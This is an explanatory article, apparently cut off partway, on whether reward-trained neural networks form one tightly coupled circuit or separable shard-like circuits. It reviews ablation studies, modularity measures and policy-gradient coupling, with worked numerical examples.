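# The one-big-circuit hypothesis: whether a neural network's behaviour comes from one tightly coupled circuit or from separable parts

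## Reward, circuits and the origin of the hypothesis

The one-big-circuit hypothesis is the conjecture that the working parts of a neural network trained by reward are too tightly coupled to divide into pieces with separate jobs, and that each reward shifts the probability of every action by changing the network as a whole. Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and computational neuroscience, named it in December 2022. He offered it as an alternative to shard theory, which predicts that a trained network will contain many loosely coupled circuits, each driving one behaviour that earned reward in the past. If the parts are separable, an engineer correcting a trained system can hope to find the one behind an unwanted behaviour and remove it, whereas in one big circuit every repair disturbs everything else to some extent.

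### Networks, policies and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and training adjusts billions of weights. A training program starts with random weights, scores the network's output on some examples, and uses calculus to find how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score. This list of sensitivities is called the gradient. The program then uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly so that the score improves, and repeats the scoring and adjustment many times.

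A policy is a network that takes in a situation and gives a probability to each possible action. The network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), for example, plays CoinRun, a platform game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. Its input is a single image of the screen, 64 pixels square, and its output includes a probability for each of nine moves. The program picks the next move at random according to these probabilities. A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, and its actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Most such networks end with a function called softmax, which converts one raw score per action into probabilities that add up to one.

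In a reward event, the training program scores an action and updates the network's weights to make that action more or less likely. Policy-gradient methods raise an action's log-probability in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out. In the simplest case, the network never receives the reward as an input, and the event only changes its weights slightly. The dispute is about which weights change and what else changes along with the rewarded action.

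### Circuits, and what happens when a part goes missing

Interpretability researchers use "circuit" in two related ways. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that join them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a neuron that detects curves gets positive input from simpler curve detectors at similar angles and negative input from those at opposing angles, and researchers can read this arrangement directly from the weights. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) use larger building blocks and define a circuit as the part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. Neither definition requires a circuit to be separate from the rest of the network, so the same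 neuron can belong to several circuits.

The building blocks in the second case come from the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a set of layers that pass information through a shared channel, the residual stream. For each token in the text, the stream holds a long list of numbers, which is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything that earlier layers have added. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel; each head reads information from the stream at one token and writes it into the stream at another. An MLP layer contains ordinary neurons, which process the stream at each token separately and add their result back in.

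This design allows separate parts but does not guarantee them. A head works with only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or tens of thousands, so two heads can avoid interacting by writing to slices that do not overlap. But the stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and that dozens of layers share the stream in a deep model.

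To find out what a part of a network does, researchers switch it off and see what fails. They call this ablation. Wang and colleagues used it on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, to explain how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that the model uses a simple method. It finds the names so far, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They attributed most of this behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

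Setting a head's output to zero is a crude way to switch it off, because later layers may rely on the output's usual average value, and the results were noisy. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names, which erases the information about who did what but keeps the grammar. Researchers can then test whether the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, and whether it fails when they ablate the circuit itself. OpenAI applies the same two tests, and calls a circuit "sufficient" if it passes the first and "necessary" if it passes the second.

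Ablation can make a part of a network look dispensable when other parts compensate for its loss. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads that normally do not copy the name began to do so. They also found that the model could lose any one MLP layer after the first and still do the task, but failed completely when it lost all of them together. When removing a part does impair a behaviour, this shows that the behaviour needed the part, but not what else the part was for.

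### Millidge's post

In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Millidge tried to understand somebody else's research programme on how rewards shape what a learner comes to value. A shard, in this theory, is a computation that is active in certain contexts, steers behaviour, and grew stronger through similar rewards in the past. Millidge had found the notion "slightly esoteric and confusing", and warned readers that he might still be missing something.

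He had wondered why an agent trained on reward would repeat rewarded behaviours instead of pursuing reward itself. By then he had concluded that this happens because policy-gradient training stores responses. The trained network maps a situation to an action that worked before, and need not calculate which action would bring the most reward. He still did not understand why the stored responses should split into shards, or what it could mean for shards to compete.

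Millidge's best guess was that shard theory makes the empirical claim that training tends to build relatively independent subnetworks, each of which implements a behaviour that was rewarded. On this reading, a new situation activates each subnetwork more strongly the more it resembles the situations where that behaviour was rewarded. The subnetworks "compete" only in the sense that a function like softmax combines their contributions, so increasing one action's share reduces the rest. Millidge was less sure about alliances between shards, but suggested that the early part of one circuit might feed another, so that the two become active together and perhaps merge. A commenter replied that some shards might influence actions directly while others compete for control of a shared planning module. Such a network would be a hybrid, because its motives would be separate but some of its machinery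 would be shared.

He then listed other ways a policy network could work. It might do most of its processing on the input side, comparing the situation with past rewarded ones to work out what it calls for, settling on an abstract action such as "eat lollipop", and translating that into muscle movements. Any separable parts of such a network would be "perceptual shards", or competing interpretations of the scene. Alternatively, all the circuits might be tightly coupled and impossible to separate meaningfully, so that "each reward event subtly increases and decreases the probabilities of all options" by altering every aspect of the network. He called this the "one-big-circuit" perspective and said only that it "may be correct".

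The evidence he had in 2022 was thin, and he judged it mixed. Evidence from image networks seemed to favour one big circuit. In InceptionV1, curve detectors feed fur detectors, which feed dog detectors, and features in a higher layer tend to depend on many features below. (In the version he cross-posted to a forum, he added the exception that different branches of that network do look specialised for certain kinds of visual input.) Evidence from transformers seemed to favour separate circuits, since researchers had isolated one for induction, which continues repeated patterns, and the one for names in GPT-2 small. He thought the architecture might help explain the contrast, because transformers have many more parameters and their layers add to a running sum, whereas deep image networks build each layer's features out of the previous layer's.

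The transformer evidence is weaker than it may look. The two circuits he cited overlap. Wang and colleagues list induction heads among the 26 heads that handle names, and report that these heads contributed to the task in an unexpected way. Isolating a circuit for a behaviour shows that a small part of the network can carry out most of it, but a different experiment is needed to show whether that part also does other things.

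A larger gap was that none of these networks had learned from reward. InceptionV1 learned to label photographs and GPT-2 to predict text. Millidge knew of "almost zero studies" of the internals of reasonably large policy-gradient networks. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems he drew up shortly afterwards, that there had not been much work on reverse-engineering them. One of the few examples he cited was the CoinRun network. Researchers had edited its weights by hand to blind it to buzzsaws, after which buzzsaws ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. This result supports separable parts, though it comes from a small network that played a single game.

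### Three claims in one

Millidge's description conflates three claims: that every action's probability changes, that every weight changes, and that the network has no separable parts. Each can be true or false independently of the others.

Rewarding one action changes the probability of every action almost as a matter of arithmetic, because the probabilities must sum to 1. This happens even in a policy that is just a table, with one stored score for each action in each situation and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose three actions in some situation have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reward raises the first action's score until its probability is 0.6. The other two probabilities then fall to 0.24 and 0.16, although their scores have not changed and the table is fully separable. A stronger version of the claim is that a reward in one situation also shifts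 the probabilities in other situations. This doesn't happen in the table, but it might in a network. The extent to which a change made for one behaviour alters another is usually called coupling.

An update that changes every weight doesn't show that the network is a single circuit either. A network could consist of two subnetworks with no connections between them, each adding its own contribution to the score of every action. Both contribute to the rewarded choice, so the gradient can reach every weight in both, yet deleting one would not change what the other computes. Conversely, if the training program updates only the last layer of a tightly coupled network, most of the weights stay the same and the network remains tightly coupled. If the update is smaller than the precision with which the computer stores the weights, no weight or probability changes, and this also has no bearing on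 whether the network has separable parts.

The number of changed weights and shifts in the probabilities of unrewarded actions are therefore poor evidence about whether a network has separable parts. Testing for separability requires changing or removing a part and measuring the effect on the rest.

### How separate is separate?

A network is modular to the extent that it divides into parts that one can change or remove with little effect on what the others do. Modularity is a matter of degree, and no one expects the parts of a working network to have no influence on each other at all.

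Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave the standard account of the middle ground between one tightly coupled system and fully separable parts. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after several hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. In his illustrative table, heat passes between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 100 if they share a room and 1 or 2 if they don't. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a short period but not over a long one. A network could behave similarly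 under training, with one reward event leaving other behaviours almost unchanged and many thousands of events adding up to a large change.

There are several measures of how separable a network's parts are. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) defines a module's isolation as the share of its connection weight that stays inside it, so a group of neurons with 90 units of weight among its own members and 10 units leading elsewhere scores 0.9. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) uses a measure from network science that is high when links are dense within groups and sparse between them. It applies this measure to both the wiring and the correlations in the neurons' activity, because groups can be separate in one but not the other.

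Neuroscience has a stricter test, double dissociation, which looks at what the parts do. Removing part A harms function A and spares function B, and removing part B does the reverse. This also comes in degrees, since removing a part can greatly harm its own function and slightly harm the other. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define modularity this way and warn that a computation can be modular even if no neuron is specialised. Two computations can each involve every neuron in a layer and still occupy different directions in the layer's activity. Removing directions can then separate them, but removing neurons will not.

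## The case for one big circuit

Training adjusts all of a neural network's weights at once to improve a single score. No one assigns functions to the network's parts, so its internal organisation is a by-product of training. The case for one big circuit is that training tends to reuse the same components for many behaviours and does almost nothing to keep those behaviours separate.

### Why training might mix functions together

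The training program finds the gradient by backpropagation. After running the network forward, it works back from the output to calculate how much a small change in each neuron's activity would have affected the score. A weight's gradient is the activity of the neuron that feeds it multiplied by the sensitivity of the score to the neuron it feeds. The gradient is zero only if the first neuron was silent or a small change in the second would not have affected the score. Zero gradients are rare in large language models. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, report that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of training by reward, although most of the resulting changes vanish when the computer rounds the weights. A reward for one answer therefore produces a gradient for almost every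 weight, including those that other behaviours need.

Later layers also build on earlier ones, so a change to an early feature, such as a curve detector in an image network, can affect the many later features that use it. Some theory suggests that training favours this sharing. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied a simplified network with several types of input and several types of output. The researchers set switches by hand to open one input route and one output route at a time. With ten of each there are 100 tasks, and the network can solve them either through a separate middle pathway for each task or through one pathway shared by all 100. A weight's gradient adds up contributions from every task that uses it, so weights in the shared pathway learn faster. The shared pathway removes most of the error before the dedicated ones have learned much, leaving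 little error to train them.

Shared pathways dominated reliably only when training covered about 40% or more of the input–output combinations. They did not dominate when the weights started out large, because the random initial connections then provided enough features to solve the tasks without much further change. Unrelated behaviours may have less to share than these tasks, in which every route required the same mapping from items to outputs.

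Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, found a similar tendency in ordinary networks without hand-set switches. Their network received an item and one of three contexts, and had to produce the item's properties, some of which applied in every context and some in only one. No neuron in the trained network was specific to one context. One group of neurons was active in every context, and three others were each active in two. Each of these three groups also contributed to properties that did not apply in the current context, and the other groups learned to cancel the resulting errors, so disturbing one group would upset the balance.

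Jarvis and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, this arrangement learns the task faster than any alternative available to it. Sharing increased as they added contexts: with five contexts, each context-dependent group was active in four of them. When they added a second hidden layer, all the contexts shared the first hidden layer completely. They still describe the groups as functional modules because each has a definite role. Their result is good evidence that training reuses neurons, but weaker evidence that the network has no parts.

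### No price on connections

Ordinary training also does little to remove unnecessary connections. It strengthens a link between two functions if the link helps even slightly, and the training loss doesn't penalise a link that makes no difference. Many training programs add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, but this penalises one large weight more than several small ones with the same total, so it tends to spread a function across more weights.

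Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested how selection for shorter wiring affects modularity. They evolved small networks to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input both contained a target pattern. A network can process each half separately and then combine the results, so a modular solution exists. When selection depended on accuracy alone, networks scored 0.18 on a standard measure of modularity after 25,000 generations, and the left and right inputs did not fall into separate groups in any trial. When selection also favoured shorter wiring, the score was 0.42 and the inputs separated in 56% of trials.

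A wider search found perfectly accurate networks at many levels of modularity, which helps explain why selecting for accuracy did not produce modules. The networks that evolved under a wiring penalty also adapted faster when the task switched from "both halves" to "either half", taking a median of 3 generations compared with 65 for the others. These networks changed by random mutation, though, and gradient descent (the repeated small weight adjustments of ordinary training) might behave differently.

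Language models trained by gradient descent now provide comparable evidence. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They looked for the smallest set of parts that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. However, making a model of a given size sparser also made it less capable.

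This suggests that ordinary training spreads simple functions over far more parts than they need. The functions may still be separable, because Gao and colleagues counted individual neurons and channels, and separable functions can share neurons. The restriction also didn't isolate circuits completely. The four main components that close strings had 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit used only 9 of them.

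Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue more broadly that conventional training causes behaviours that should be independent to interfere with each other. Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved some of these networks by repeatedly choosing which pictures to breed. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels forms an image, which makes the two kinds of network easy to compare. In the evolved network for a butterfly, most neurons showed simple patterns with the butterfly's symmetry. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular and asymmetric, although the finished picture was almost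 identical.

Kumar and colleagues call such representations "entangled" and also "fractured", by which they mean that the network computes the same thing several times in disconnected places. This half of their hypothesis fits badly with one big circuit, since the duplicates are at least partly separate. Their hypothesis is also about large models, but they have tested it only on toy ones.

Networks trained by gradient descent need not be this disordered. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of a picture-drawing network, and penalised the first network when its activity was hard to compress. The first network still drew the butterfly, but its neurons showed much more regular patterns. Regular patterns are not the same as separable parts, but the result supports the view that ordinary training allows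 disorder because the training score doesn't penalise it, and that a different score can reduce it.

### What one reward does to a policy

These arguments make coupling plausible, but they don't show how much a reward for one behaviour should change another. The mathematics of policy gradients gives a more exact answer. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Let A be the advantage, meaning how much better than expected the action turned out, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A single reward event then changes the weights θ by

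Δθ = η A ∇ log π(a|s)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the gradient of the action's log-probability.

Softmax computes the probabilities from the raw scores, or logits, z by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The log-probability of the chosen action is therefore its own logit minus the logarithm of that total:

log π(a|s) = z_a − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

A small increase in logit k changes the first term only if k is the chosen action, and it changes the second term in proportion to π_k, the current probability of action k. The gradient with respect to logit k is therefore

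1[k = a] − π_k

where 1[k = a] equals 1 for the chosen action and 0 for all others. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out what this implies. A reward pushes the chosen action's logit up by ηA(1 − π_a) and every other logit down by ηAπ_k, so the pushes add up to zero. An action that already has a probability of 0.9 gets only a small push when it earns a reward, and the likeliest alternatives lose the most.

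This holds for any softmax policy, including one that is only a table of scores. In such a table, rewarding one action can also raise the probability of another. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, and the first earns a reward with ηA equal to 0.3. Its probability rises to 0.156, and the second's falls to 0.785. The third's rises from 0.05 to 0.059 because its logit falls much less than the second's.

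The more important question is what happens in other situations, for which a network uses the same weights. For a small update, the effect on any log-probability is roughly the sum, over all the weights, of how far each weight moved multiplied by how sensitive the log-probability is to it. For action b in another situation s′ this gives

Δ log π(b|s′) ≈ η A ∇ log π(b|s′) · ∇ log π(a|s)

The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, rewarding a in s makes b more likely in s′. If it is negative, b becomes less likely, and if it is zero, the reward has no effect on b to a first approximation.

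The same calculation for logits instead of log-probabilities gives the neural tangent kernel, a grid of numbers that measures how much a push on each logit in one situation moves each logit in another. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) uses this kernel to derive the effect of one training example on another. *Janus-MOPD* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to language models that learn from their own answers, and splits the effect into three factors: the direction in which training pushes the logits in the first situation, the kernel that links the two situations, and the softmax that turns logit changes into probability changes in the second. Given the current probabilities, only the kernel depends on the network's internal organisation.

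The kernel also changes during training. It stays nearly constant only in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small learning rates. Two behaviours that hardly affect each other early in training may therefore become coupled later, or the reverse.

### A policy with six weights

For example, a very small policy might describe each situation by two numbers, called features, and have three actions. Each action's logit is a weighted sum of the two features, and each action has its own two weights, so the policy has six weights. In a linear policy like this, the kernel between two situations reduces to the inner product of their features.

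All six weights start at zero, so every action has a probability of 1/3. In situation s1, with features (1, 0), the policy takes action 1 and earns a reward with an advantage of 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the update changes action 1's logit in s1 by 0.3 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.2 and each of the other two by 0.3 × (−1/3) = −0.1. Only the three weights attached to the first feature change, because the second feature is zero. The probabilities in s1 become about 0.403, 0.299 and 0.299.

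Suppose a second situation, s2, has features (0.6, 0.8). Its inner product with s1 is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so its logits move 0.6 times as far as those of s1, by +0.12, −0.06 and −0.06. The probability of action 1 in s2 rises to about 0.374, although the policy has never received a reward there. If s2 instead had features (0, 1), the inner product would be zero and its logits would not change. If it had features (−0.6, 0.8), the inner product would be negative and action 1 would become less likely.

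The last row of the table below repeats the experiment with s1 at (0.8, 0.6) and s2 at (−0.6, 0.8).

| Features of s1 | Features of s2 | Inner product | Weights changed | Action 1 in s2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 3 of 6 | 0.374 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 of 6 | 0.333 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 3 of 6 | 0.295 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.333 |

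In this last case both features are active in both situations, and the reward changes all six weights. The two weights for action 1 rise by 0.16 and 0.12, and those for each of the other actions fall by 0.08 and 0.06. But action 1's logit in s2 changes by 0.16 × (−0.6) + 0.12 × 0.8, which is zero. The other two logits in s2 don't change either, so the policy there stays the same. In s1 the probabilities become 0.403, 0.299 and 0.299, as they did with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The results match because (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are that earlier pair rotated by about 37 degrees, and rotation does not affect inner products.

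An update that changes every weight can therefore leave another behaviour unchanged, while the update in the first row changes only half the weights and does affect the other behaviour. This weakens the argument from backpropagation. Dense gradients show that a reward could affect every behaviour, but its effects on a given behaviour may cancel out. The hypothesis holds only if the gradients of unrelated situations usually overlap substantially.

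Large overlaps would show only that behaviours are coupled during training, because two disconnected subnetworks that both contribute to every action would also produce them.

### Overlap in large networks

In some networks, an update can strongly affect behaviour in situations it did not include. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states for a typical Atari-playing agent. The share was far smaller when the agent learned only a linear function. But these agents always choose the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in the estimates can change the choice when two actions are nearly tied.

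The most direct evidence for large overlap in language models comes from *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026). A language model turns the text so far into a final list of features, then multiplies that list by a set of weights for each token to get the logits. Its kernel therefore has two parts. The first comes from these final weights and is the inner product of the two texts' features, as in the six-weight policy. The second comes from all the earlier layers.

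Tomihari measured the first part using cosine similarity, which is the inner product after scaling both lists to length 1. The average between different samples was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, close to the 0.6 in the first row of the table. The lowest value in Pythia was 0.247, so every pair overlapped. Tomihari also proved that when no inner product is negative, this part of the update favours the rewarded token over all others in every context, even those unrelated to the one where it was rewarded. This could help explain why language models give less varied answers after training by reward.

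The practical effect may be smaller than these averages suggest. Much of the similarity could come from a component that all the feature lists share. A push along that component raises a token's log-probability everywhere, but this matters little where the token was already extremely unlikely. The earlier layers can also add to the effect or cancel it. Tomihari argues that effective learning depends on the earlier layers' contribution, the second part of the kernel, because the first part hardly distinguishes one text from another.

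Common training methods, such as GRPO, also remove some of the overlap. GRPO samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting advantages sum to zero within each group, so any part of the gradient common to all the answers cancels out. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model separately on maths, science, code and logic, and compared the total changes to the weights. The average cosine similarity between tasks was about 0.00001. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.00003, so the updates overlapped no more than chance would predict. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate example answers, the similarities ranged from about 0.1 to 1.

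This is the strongest evidence against large overlap, though it has limits. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the network, and tested only one fairly small model. Tasks can also affect each other even when their updates have near-zero similarity, as when training on maths raised the model's science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%. The formula for spillover compares one task's update with the gradients of the other task's answers, which need not point in the same direction as the other task's update.

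Even a correct measurement of the whole model's gradients can miss some of the coupling. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score fell from 66.49 to 57.66 during the last two stages. Yet in a separate run that trained on all four subjects together, the model's overall gradients for maths and question answering stayed nearly perpendicular. The gradients often conflicted or agreed within individual layers, but these effects mostly cancelled out across the whole model.

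Ding and colleagues attribute much of the damage to curvature, which the first-order formula leaves out. A model that has just finished training on maths is near a low point of its maths error, where the gradient is close to zero. The formula therefore predicts little harm from any small change, but the error can still rise steeply in some directions. The researchers found that the maths error curved four to seven times as sharply along the directions they had identified as harmful as along comparable random ones.

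They also found that training on the two subjects mostly changed different neurons, but that both subjects relied on many of the same ones. When they took the 10% of neurons in each layer that changed most for each subject, less than 19% of the neurons in the two sets combined were in both. For the most active neurons, the figure was about 52%. We would expect this kind of sharing under the one-big-circuit hypothesis. But the damage was uneven across the network. By undoing a small, selected part of the later changes, Ding and colleagues recovered 57.4% of the maths accuracy lost during question-answering training, with little effect on question answering itself.

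## The case for separable circuits

Shard theory starts from the same weight updates as the one-big-circuit hypothesis, but expects them to build many circuits, each tied to the situations in which it led to reward. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022, mainly to explain how people come to have their values. They define a shard of value as the contextually activated computations "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events", meaning those shaped by similar past rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope called reward "the chisel that shapes those values", rather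 than what the learner values.

### From one reward to a circuit

David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a baby whose cortex starts with random connections, so its first movements are random. One of them eventually brings a lollipop to its tongue, and the sugar triggers the baby's inborn reward circuitry. This circuitry cannot recognise lollipops or identify which thought led to the reward. Udell suggests that it follows a crude rule, such as strengthening any computation that ran in the last 30 seconds but not just before then. One of these computations responded to a bright red disc in the centre of the baby's view by producing a reaching movement. It becomes more likely to run the next time a red disc appears, and if reaching works again, it grows stronger. The rule also strengthens any twitches at the time, but twitches don't reliably lead to lollipops, so later rewards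 don't keep strengthening them.

Circuits can link up in the same way. If the baby cries and an adult brings a lollipop close, the red disc triggers the reaching circuit, and the reward then strengthens both crying and reaching. Udell calls a simple circuit like the reaching one a subshard, and expects a typical shard to be a chain of many subshards.

Policy-gradient training can produce something similar in an artificial network. A simple example is a policy with two inputs, one for a red disc and one for a voice, and two actions, reaching and keeping still. Two neurons connect the inputs to the actions, and each outputs zero when its weighted input is negative. The disc neuron weights the disc by 0.5 and the voice by −0.5, and the voice neuron does the reverse. Each neuron's activity is multiplied by an output weight of 0.2 and added to the score for reaching, while the score for keeping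 still stays at zero.

When only the disc is present, the disc neuron has an activity of 0.5 and the voice neuron is silent. The score for reaching is 0.1, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.525. Suppose the policy reaches and earns a reward with an advantage of 1. The learning rate is also 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the changes easy to see. The upward push on the score is 1 − 0.525 = 0.475. The disc neuron's output weight rises by 0.475 times its activity, or 0.238, and its weight from the disc rises by 0.475 times the old output weight, or 0.095. The voice neuron's weights don't change. The table shows the effect of this reward and a second one in the same situation.

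| | Disc neuron's weight from the disc | Disc neuron's output weight | Chance of reaching for the disc | Chance of reaching at the voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reward | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| After one reward | 0.595 | 0.438 | 0.565 | 0.525 |
| After two rewards | 0.785 | 0.697 | 0.633 | 0.525 |

The second reward has a larger effect than the first because the gradient of each of these two weights depends on the size of the other. A circuit that already helps in some context therefore learns faster there, until the probability gets close to 1 and the updates shrink.

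Policy gradients strengthen active computations that favoured the chosen action but, unlike Udell's rule, weaken those that opposed it. If the disc neuron's output weight had been −0.2, its activity would have counted against reaching, and the reward would have made it respond less to the disc. Policy gradients could therefore sort neurons by context more precisely than a rule that strengthens everything active at the time.

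### What could keep circuits apart

The two circuits in this example stay separate because the voice neuron is inactive when the reward arrives, so its weights receive no gradient. If different situations activate different neurons, rewards in one situation do not change the circuits for the others.

A reward leaves the voice neuron's weights unchanged only if that neuron is completely inactive. If its weight from the disc is 0.1 instead of −0.5, it becomes slightly active when the disc appears. The first reward then changes its weights too, and the chance of reaching at the voice rises from 0.525 to 0.531. Many language models use smoother activation rules that shrink negative values without setting them exactly to zero. Each update also covers many tokens, so a neuron that is inactive for one may be active for another. This fits with Miahi and Belilovsky's finding that nearly every weight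 in a large language model receives some gradient at each step. In such models, inactivity can reduce a reward's effect on other circuits but rarely eliminates it.

For circuits to be separable, training also has to make the right neurons inactive in each context. Jarvis and colleagues' network received a separate signal for each context but developed no context-specific neurons, because it learned faster by sharing neurons across contexts. Circuits might separate more for behaviours that have less in common.

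Another possible source of separation is the running sum in transformers, which Millidge mentioned in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*. A simple case shows why adding might keep circuits apart better than multiplying. Suppose two layers each multiply a number x, the first by a and the second by b. If the second layer sees only the first one's output, the result is abx, and removing the first layer leaves nothing. If each layer instead adds its output to what it received, the result is

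(1 + a)(1 + b)x = x + ax + bx + abx

When a and b are both 0.1, each layer contributes 0.1x directly and their interaction adds only 0.01x. Removing the first layer reduces the second layer's total contribution from 0.11x to 0.1x, so the two are nearly independent. When a and b are both 1, removing the first layer halves the second layer's contribution.

Depth weakens the argument. With 50 such layers, each adding a tenth of what it receives, the final signal is about 117 times the original. The original signal and the layers' direct responses to it account for only 6 of those 117, and the rest comes from layers acting on each other's output. This is a worst case, because it assumes that every layer reads everything the earlier ones wrote, and real layers can read and write in different directions. Addition therefore makes separate circuits possible, but training may not produce them.

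The third argument is that a policy that faces many tasks can be more efficient if it solves a recurring subproblem once and reuses the solution, which favours parts with specific functions. These parts would differ from the circuits that Millidge took shard theory to predict. Removing a part that recognises red discs, for example, would harm every behaviour that involves red discs, whichever reward produced that behaviour. Reuse may therefore work against having a separate module for each rewarded behaviour.

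### Modules in simulated evolution

The best-known evidence that varied tasks produce modules comes from evolutionary simulations by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005). They evolved networks towards goals that kept changing but always combined the same subgoals. In the eight-pixel task that Clune, Mouret and Lipson later borrowed, the goal might switch from "both halves" to "either half". The networks evolved a module for each subgoal, and a few mutations could then rewire the modules when the goal changed. When the goal stayed fixed, evolution produced non-modular networks that adapted more slowly. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated changes guide a population to a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together, and that the networks in this region seem to be modular.

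Clune and colleagues showed that penalizing connections can produce modules even when the goal never changes. The penalty produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at their most effective, and clearly more than when the goals changed too slowly. Combining the penalty with varying goals gave the highest modularity. Modularity remained high when the researchers shuffled the inputs' positions, so the result did not depend on physically separate inputs. It also held when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length.

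The modules often corresponded to recognisable parts of the task. In 39% of the trials with a connection cost, the best network contained a pair of neurons whose outputs were always correct for the questions about the left and right halves. No network evolved for accuracy alone had such a pair. The typical network evolved with the cost scored 100% on the task, compared with 98% for one evolved without it, perhaps because it had fewer connections to tune. But the cost also raised modularity scores, by a smaller amount, on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels, so a higher score for the wiring isn't enough to show that a network has divided its task into separate functions.

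Ordinary training barely penalises connections, so it lacks that source of modules. It is harder to judge whether it provides suitably varying goals. Language models and game-playing agents often face many tasks with common subproblems, which resembles Kashtan and Alon's set-up. But training programs usually mix the tasks together, so each update averages over several of them and the overall goal stays the same. The input also indicates which task the network faces, so one fixed set of weights can handle them all, and being easy to rewire gives no advantage. Training in stages, such as maths followed by creative writing, changes the goal only a few times, whereas the simulated populations went through many changes. The simulations identify conditions under which modules arise, but give only weak grounds for expecting them in a policy trained in the usual way.

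### How shards could compete and combine

If separate circuits do form, they still have to produce a single action, and softmax makes them compete even if nothing connects them. Suppose the only actions are reaching and turning towards a voice, and one circuit gives reaching a score of 1 while another gives turning a score of 1.5. Softmax then gives reaching a probability of 0.38. Without the second circuit, the score for turning would be zero and the probability of reaching would be 0.73, even though the reaching circuit is the same.

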